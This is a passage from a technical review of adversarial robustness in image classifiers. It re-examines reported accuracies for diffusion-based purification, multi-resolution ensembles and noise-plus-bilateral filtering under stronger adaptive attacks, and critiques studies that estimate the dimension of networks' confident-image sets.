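In its first tests, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 (512 test images) under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255. The best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24%. DiffPure also resisted kinds of attack that usually defeat adversarially trained networks, because it isn't trained on any particular attack. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it can't correct colour-related corruptions, since diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

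One of their experiments already pointed to a problem. When they replaced the random backward process with an equivalent one that adds no new noise, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

### What purification does to an image

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that a PGD attack moved CIFAR-10 images an L2 distance of about 1.08 from the originals, and that purification increased this distance to 3.64. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory, because their upper bound on the distance starts at the length of the perturbation and grows with *t*\*. The purified images could still be natural, since a diffusion model can redraw fine detail in many natural ways. By a standard statistical measure, purification did make the attacked images more like clean ones as a group, but better values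 on this measure did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

The filter's own randomness affected its output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. Yuezhang and Wei therefore fixed the random numbers and gave the attacker the same ones. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a different attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. These figures show how much the filter achieves without the help of randomness. They don't predict accuracy in use, because a real attacker rarely knows the random numbers in advance.

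With the random numbers fixed, the filter shrank random perturbations to about 23% of their original length. Yuezhang and Wei say that it shrinks them in off-manifold directions and largely preserves on-manifold changes. The filter therefore behaves roughly as a corruption-robust network should under step 2 of the argument, but the system still mislabelled about three quarters of the attacked images.

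Very different filters can have an average of 23%. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a filter that kept 164 directions intact and erased the others would have this average, since √(164/3,072) ≈ 0.231. So would one that shrank every direction equally, or one that amplified a single direction 12.8 times and erased the rest. Testing with random noise would hardly distinguish these filters, but an attacker could very easily exploit the last one. Even the filter that shrank every direction equally would pass on about a quarter of the attacker's perturbation, which is often enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

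*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers rarely restore the response to the clean image. More often, they smooth or redirect the perturbation.

### Hidden gradients and repeated attempts

A fair test of a defence requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. For DiffPure, this means computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation that approximates the gradient. Others computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this shortcut works for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but works much less well for diffusion models.

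Later tests that used the full gradient, averaged over many random runs, measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 46.84% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 48.93% under their strongest attack. They also concluded that purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding the most effective direction. The classification error still rose steeply in that direction.

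Kassis and colleagues went further and questioned the idea that purification returns images to the manifold at all. The formula for a perfect diffusion model assumes exact knowledge of how probable each noisy image is. A real diffusion model estimates this with a neural network, and that network has errors an attacker can exploit. Their theorem says that an attack using the full gradient of the system in effect solves

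$$\max_{\{\theta_x^t\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim \mathrm{DBP}_{\{\theta_x^t\}}(x)}\big[\Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid\hat x)\big]$$

DBP stands for diffusion-based purification, and θ with the indices *x* and *t* stands for the denoising network acting on input *x* at step *t*. The attacker never alters the network's trained weights, but the network's output at each step depends on the image it receives, so changing the input image changes the output at every step.

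The proof expresses the probability of a wrong label as an average over the random paths that denoising can take. If the functions involved are smooth, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients along the paths, and each path's gradient passes through every use of the denoising network. The attack therefore acts on the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and can push the purified images towards an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but doesn't establish how often it succeeds.

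The same reasoning applies to any learned filter. Training on random noise makes a filter accurate for typical noise. But the filter and classifier together form a single function from pixels to labels, with its own gradient and worst-case inputs, so the combined system still has a gap between average and worst-case performance.

Kassis and colleagues report two faults in earlier tests. The first is inaccurate gradients, which they found even in code meant to compute gradients exactly. When they corrected the gradients but otherwise followed the usual procedure, they measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because 62.11% matches the score that Liu and colleagues report for an improved version of DiffPure. Their score for the original version under the same attack is 55.96%.

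The second fault is that testers purified each attacked image only once. Suppose an attacked image gets the wrong label in 10% of purifications. It will pass a single test 90% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an image as robust only if the classifier was right after each of several purifications. This rule suits a spam filter, which lets attackers try as often as they like, but it is too strict for a system that allows only one attempt. Kassis and colleagues also proposed taking a majority vote over the purified copies, so that a few wrong labels don't change the result.

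The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the test. All the tests use a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the last two rows use a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| Full gradients, 200 attack steps (Liu and colleagues) | 48.93% |
| Corrected gradients, all of 20 purifications must succeed (Kassis and colleagues) | 30.86% |
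| Corrected gradients, all of 10 purifications must succeed (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote over 10 purifications (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% |

An earlier test of the larger classifier under the ten-purification rule gave a score of 36.91%, but it used a different attack and, according to Kassis and colleagues, faulty gradients. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, DiffPure's corrected scores were 12% to 21% when every purification had to succeed and 30% to 33% with a majority vote.

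The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Standard software doesn't compute gradients through this guidance by default, so the original test was run without a meaningful gradient and gave a robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the gradient restored, accuracy fell to 2.73% when all 128 purified versions of an image had to be classified correctly, and to 25.78% with a majority vote.

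Kassis and colleagues also tested smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, which Gaussian noise hides less well than it hides fine grain. Even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. The attack used a measure of visual similarity to keep the changes inconspicuous, instead of the limit of 8/255 per colour value, so these results aren't directly comparable with those obtained under that limit. They fit the shift towards low frequencies that Yin and colleagues observed after adversarial training.

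### Noisy copies at several resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built the filtering into the classifier. Their design imitates the human eye, which makes small movements and sees an object at several levels of sharpness.

For CIFAR-10, the system makes four copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise to each copy, enlarges it to full size, and adds more noise along with small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. A single network then processes all four copies together. Separate classifiers use the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves features of a dog in earlier layers.

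A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the median or *k*-th highest value for each class instead of the average, so one layer's extreme score can't determine the classification.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. They also found that perturbations computed against the system tended to look like the target class, and took this as a sign of robustness.

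In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the system suffered from gradient masking, meaning that its gradient doesn't lead towards nearby errors. Randomness made the error surface extremely jagged, and CrossMax blocked useful gradients. They also tested the original attack on an easier task, a modified network in which every image was certain to have an error nearby. The attack found the error only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the reported scores.

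They trained the defence with its official code and first reproduced a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A longer standard attack lowered it to 54.0%. Attacks adapted to the defence's combination rule and randomness lowered it to about 11%, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 47.9% to about 14%. The tests used only 100 images from each dataset, but the drops are far larger than the sampling error.

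The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the size limit to each round separately, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version.

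Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the system under properly limited attacks, which is well above 14% but less than half of the original claim. He also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, chose the same labels as the model for two altered images, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. But these were selected examples, and the pictures were very small. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations looked meaningful and others didn't.

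The system was easy to attack even though its gradients looked like objects. Such gradients, which Srinivas and colleagues studied in robust networks, are therefore weak evidence that a network gives little weight to off-manifold changes in the worst case.

### Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter

A simpler filter needs no second neural network. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 to every colour value and then smooth the image repeatedly, both in training and in use. A bilateral filter replaces the value *I*(*p*) of each pixel with a weighted average over its neighbours *q*:

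$$I_{\text{new}}(p)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{q} I(q)\,G_s(\|p-q\|)\,G_r(|I(p)-I(q)|)$$

Here *G*_s and *G*_r are bell curves and *W* makes the weights sum to one. Neighbouring pixels count less if they are far away or have a very different colour, so the filter smooths flat areas but keeps edges sharp.

In theory, combining a filter with random noise should stop more attacks than either does alone, because they work against error regions of different shapes. An ideal filter pushes a perturbed image back towards the manifold, which corrects errors at the edge of the attacker's range but not those in a thin region that extends close to the original image. Random noise moves the image out of such a thin region but is less useful against a broad one.

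A small network without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity attack at about 8/255. The bilateral filter alone raised it to 1.0%, noise alone to 25.5%, and both together to 36.5%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the combination was no better than noise alone.

Stalder and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. When the attack averaged its gradient over random draws, the combined defence on the small network fell from 36.5% to 18.9%. The best version of the filter, which used more rounds of smoothing, fell from 47.3% to 30.8%. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from misleading gradients. The true figures may be even lower, because this attack averaged only two draws per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that averaging more draws kept helping up to about 100.

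The filter worked best when combined with adversarial training. With both, a large network reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that allows for randomness. A network of the same design had reached 71.41% without the filter, using three times as much generated training data. Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that replaces the random noise with its average. The filter still helped against this attack, but its extra advantage against large perturbations disappeared, and they suspect that gradient masking had caused that advantage. The filter seems to add a few points to a network that already owes most of its robustness to adversarial training.

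### What defenders answer

Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary purifiers remove adversarial perturbations poorly, and propose training the diffusion model on such perturbations. Their method finds perturbations that mislead a classifier after denoising, reshapes them to resemble Gaussian noise, and trains the diffusion model to remove them. This training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy under their strongest attack from 48.93% to 55.76% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.31% to 35.83% on ImageNet.

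Further training on clean images left the robust accuracy of a related purifier unchanged at 47.27%, while training on adversarial perturbations raised it to 51.46%. The gain evidently came from the adversarial perturbations rather than from additional training in removing random noise.

Other defenders change the purification process. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth, low-frequency attack reduces the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own diffusion-based purifier remains substantially more robust. That result comes from the developers' own test, as did the early evidence for DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping part of the random process secret from attackers, but warn that such a design must not merely hide the gradient. When they combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, the low-frequency attack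 reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

Some protection survives corrected testing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an undefended classifier has about 0% robust accuracy, while DiffPure keeps roughly 46% to 49% when the attacker has one attempt and 39% with a majority vote over ten purifications. Both results are well below the 65% that adversarial training had already reached in 2022. The guarantees from denoised smoothing also hold within their small certified radii, because they rest on a proof rather than on a particular attack failing.

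## How many unnatural images networks classify with confidence

Most of the experiments so far slightly altered photographs. Salvatore and colleagues instead started from random static, far from any photograph, and searched for images that a network would confidently label as a cat or a truck. A standard network became confident after only tiny changes to the static. If it discounted whatever leads away from natural images, one might expect it to be unsure about nearly everything that looks like static. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this result explains adversarial examples, because if confidently labelled images of every class are spread throughout pixel space, every photograph has some of the wrong class close by.

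### Confident images and how to find them

For each class *c*, they define a network's perceptual manifold as the set

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

where *D* is the number of colour values and *p*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to the class. The word "manifold" is loose here. The probabilities change continuously, so any image in the set can change very slightly in every direction and stay in it. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all *D* dimensions for every network. What Salvatore and colleagues measured is how widely and evenly it spreads.

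They sampled the set as follows:

1. Draw every colour value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step in the direction that raises the class's log-probability fastest.
3. Move any value that has left the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 90%.

From up to a million such images they estimated the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their *D* principal directions:

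$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/18 = 2, because the first direction has most of the variance. Directions with very little variance barely affect the ratio.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is more local. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In *d* dimensions this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so its median is about 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. For the networks' sets, the estimate was still rising at a million samples, so it is only a lower limit.

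### Standard networks and CLIP

| Network | Colour values per image | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension, network | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
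| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" was at least 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a vague prompt, and white noise reaches 0.25. The set therefore excludes typical photographs, and the samples look like noise to a person.

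They also tried a meaningless string of letters as the prompt, and the dimension was indistinguishable from that for real prompts. The high dimension evidently comes from the image encoder, the search or both, rather than from how varied bedrooms are.

The participation ratios of 10 to 20 for photographs understate how many images people recognise. People still see a cat in a slightly grainy photograph, so the set of images they would call cats is also full-dimensional in the strict sense. The participation ratio barely reflects this, since adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to CIFAR-10 photographs would raise it only from 10 to about 13. Still, people don't see cats in static, so human and machine perception do differ, though by an uncertain amount.

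### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in pixel space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where *R*_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. A colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the image and the ellipsoid's centre has a variance of 1/6 in each direction. In the *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, all of that difference counts as distance. In the other *d* directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

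They chose radii between 6 and 30 so that the volume of the full-dimensional ellipsoid would roughly match the estimate for the standard network's set. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 11 at full dimension, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images averages 512.

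Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7.1, four times the longest perturbation allowed by the usual limit of 8/255. The model therefore shows a trend, but its distances are still larger than real adversarial perturbations. The trend also depends on the radii. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions would have an expected squared distance of about 468, only slightly less than that of a single point. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance.

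Dimension doesn't determine volume either, which matters for the paper's central claim of "exponential misalignment". The paper's argument is that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so networks must confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. But a network can't give an image a probability above 90% for two classes, so the sets of images it confidently assigns to the ten CIFAR-10 classes don't overlap. On average, each set fills at most a tenth of pixel space and could fill far less, although each has a measured dimension near the maximum. For example, a cube with sides half as long as those of pixel space has all 3,072 dimensions but occupies only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the space.

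### Eighteen networks compared

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and 17 with adversarial training from RobustBench's L-infinity ranking. Dimension clearly fell as robust accuracy rose, although they give no correlation coefficient. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over the ten classes.

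Classes within a network differed a great deal. The table shows three of the adversarially trained networks.

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio for individual classes | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognisable |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognisable |

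The last two rows include only the classes with recognisable samples. The first row shows that a network can become far more robust than a standard one while some of its sets remain almost full-dimensional.

They also measured how far the search moved each image. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from photographs instead of noise covered slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks similarly. Among ImageNet networks with at least 70% accuracy on clean images, dimension also fell and distance rose as robust accuracy increased.

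Even the most robust networks confidently classify many images that people can't recognise. The average participation ratio of their samples is about 25 times that of photographs, and the samples from most classes are unrecognisable. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of variation in each network's samples with those in photographs. For the most robust networks, the two were only slightly better aligned than chance. Adversarial training had made the sets of images that networks accept smaller, but the images in them still didn't vary as photographs do.

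Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. They warn that making systems behave as intended across an exponentially large range of inputs may be even harder.

### What the starting noise contributes

Every search used to measure dimension started from a noise image that varies equally in all directions. If the search changes that image only slightly, the resulting sample keeps nearly all of the noise, and its participation ratio will be high regardless of what the network has learned.

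This seems to be what happened with the standard networks. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that measuring a limited number of samples makes the participation ratio too low, roughly according to

$$\frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here *N* is the number of samples, *Q* is the number of values in each, and γ is the dimension one would measure if both were unlimited. For pure noise, the last term is zero. A million samples of 3,072 random values would therefore have a measured dimension of about 3,063, and the figure for the standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060. At ImageNet's resolution, a million samples of noise would have a measured dimension of about 130,800, close to the figure for ResNet-50.

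The individual variances are consistent with this too. For standard networks, they cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12. Measuring the noise without a network would have given almost the same dimension. CLIP fits this pattern less well, since it scored lower than noise on small images and slightly higher on full-size ones.

Starting from photographs of a single class would give a very different estimate of dimension. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.3 adds almost nothing to the variance of the photographs, so the perturbed images would have a participation ratio of about 10, even if the network confidently assigned all of them to the wrong class. Salvatore and colleagues report distances but not dimensions for searches that started from photographs.

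The lower values for robust networks partly address this objection. Those searches started from the same noise and ended with a participation ratio of about 250, so starting from noise doesn't always produce a high ratio. But they covered a squared distance of 600, which is greater than the squared distance between two random images. A search that long can overwrite most of the noise, while a short one leaves it in place. The measured dimension may therefore largely reflect the length of the search. If so, dimension and distance are not independent confirmations of the theory.

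The fixed 90% threshold probably strengthens the pattern. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. For a robust network, the search therefore has to find an image that the network classifies more confidently than a typical photograph, which takes longer.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method that starts from a training image of another class instead of a noisy image. It searches only within a flat subspace of random directions for an image that the network confidently assigns to the target class. Two flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. If the search needs 30 random directions to reach 50% confidence, the set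 of images confidently assigned to that class is therefore estimated to have 3,072 − 30 = 3,042 dimensions. For a well-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, the estimate exceeded 3,000 for every class.

So the high dimension doesn't come only from starting with static. But these searches could go any distance, so they don't show how close the confident images are. Fort and colleagues also report a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the 2026 paper. They report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the two figures can't both be right, because 98 directions would limit the ratio to about 121.

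### Why a robust network could have a large set

Fort and colleagues found the opposite relationship between dimension and robustness. They trained WideResNets of 11 widths with AutoAugment, 15 times each. The networks with higher-dimensional sets lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 and under the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Dimension was also higher with wider networks and larger training sets, while training on random labels lowered it. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the result doesn't directly contradict the comparison of 18 networks, but it does show that dimension is a poor general measure of robustness.

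Part of the explanation may be that "discounting" an off-manifold change can mean two things. A network could ignore the change and keep its label, or it could become less confident because the change makes the image unfamiliar. Step 2 of the argument is about ignoring changes, which makes the perceptual manifold larger.

Imagine a network whose output depends on 20 natural directions and not on the other 3,052. If it classifies an image as a cat with high confidence, adding any amount of noise in those 3,052 directions won't change that, so the set of images it confidently classifies as cats extends along all of them. Even if this set had no width in the 20 natural directions, the ellipsoid formula would give an expected squared distance of only 20/6 ≈ 3.3, a distance of about 1.8. That is still slightly more than the 1.74 that the limit of 8/255 allows. In this simple model, a network could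 have a 3,052-dimensional set and still resist a typical attack.

Salvatore and colleagues' claim that adversarial robustness requires a low-dimensional set therefore doesn't follow from the geometry alone. A high dimension doesn't disprove step 2 either. Noise augmentation rewards a network for keeping the correct label on a noisy image, and might even enlarge the set. The argument about adversarial noise depends more on which changes turn one confident label into another, and how small those changes can be.

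### The missing corruption-trained networks

None of the 18 networks was trained for robustness to corruptions, so this experiment doesn't test whether training with noise, AugMix or DeepAugment shrinks a network's perceptual manifold. CLIP is the closest substitute for such a network in the paper. In the Duke and Ant Group study, a CLIP classifier lost only 2.4 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise. But CLIP's perceptual manifolds are among the largest that Salvatore and colleagues measured, so its robustness to ordinary noise evidently did not make it reject static.

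In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) describe a related experiment that compares more kinds of training. They also started from white noise, but adjusted it until the network's activity at a chosen stage matched its activity for a particular photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images were matched at the late stages of standard networks, people did little better than chance, although the networks recognised these images as accurately as the original photographs.

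Adversarial training made the images clearly more recognisable, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Those perturbations were much smaller than the noise in ordinary noise augmentation, so this is only weak evidence about noise training. In a broader and more informative comparison of 26 networks, robustness on ImageNet-C did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the final-stage images were (ρ = −0.16). By this test, networks that handle corruptions better are no closer to humans in which images they assign to a class.

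Feather and colleagues' results also weaken the case for the link that Salvatore and colleagues draw between adversarial robustness and recognisable samples. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not produce significantly more recognisable images (ρ = 0.31, *P* = 0.099). Adversarial training seems to make images more recognisable, but a network's robustness is a poor predictor of how much.

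The evidence for noise training is more favourable when a system also averages over noisy copies of an image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, took a ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) and changed ImageNet photographs by up to an L2 distance of 40 to raise the score of another class. They averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The altered images took on visible features of the new class, whereas those made using a standard network only became grainier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise training from that of averaging, which is known to bring gradients closer to the manifold on its own.

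Training can also make a network less confident about static. *PixMix* (2021) presents an augmentation method that mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. A ResNet-18 trained this way to recognise places could separate random Gaussian noise from ordinary photographs perfectly, with a detection score of 100 compared with 72.2 for the baseline. But that noise was random, and a search like Salvatore and colleagues' might still find a small change to it that makes a network confidently classify it as a cat.
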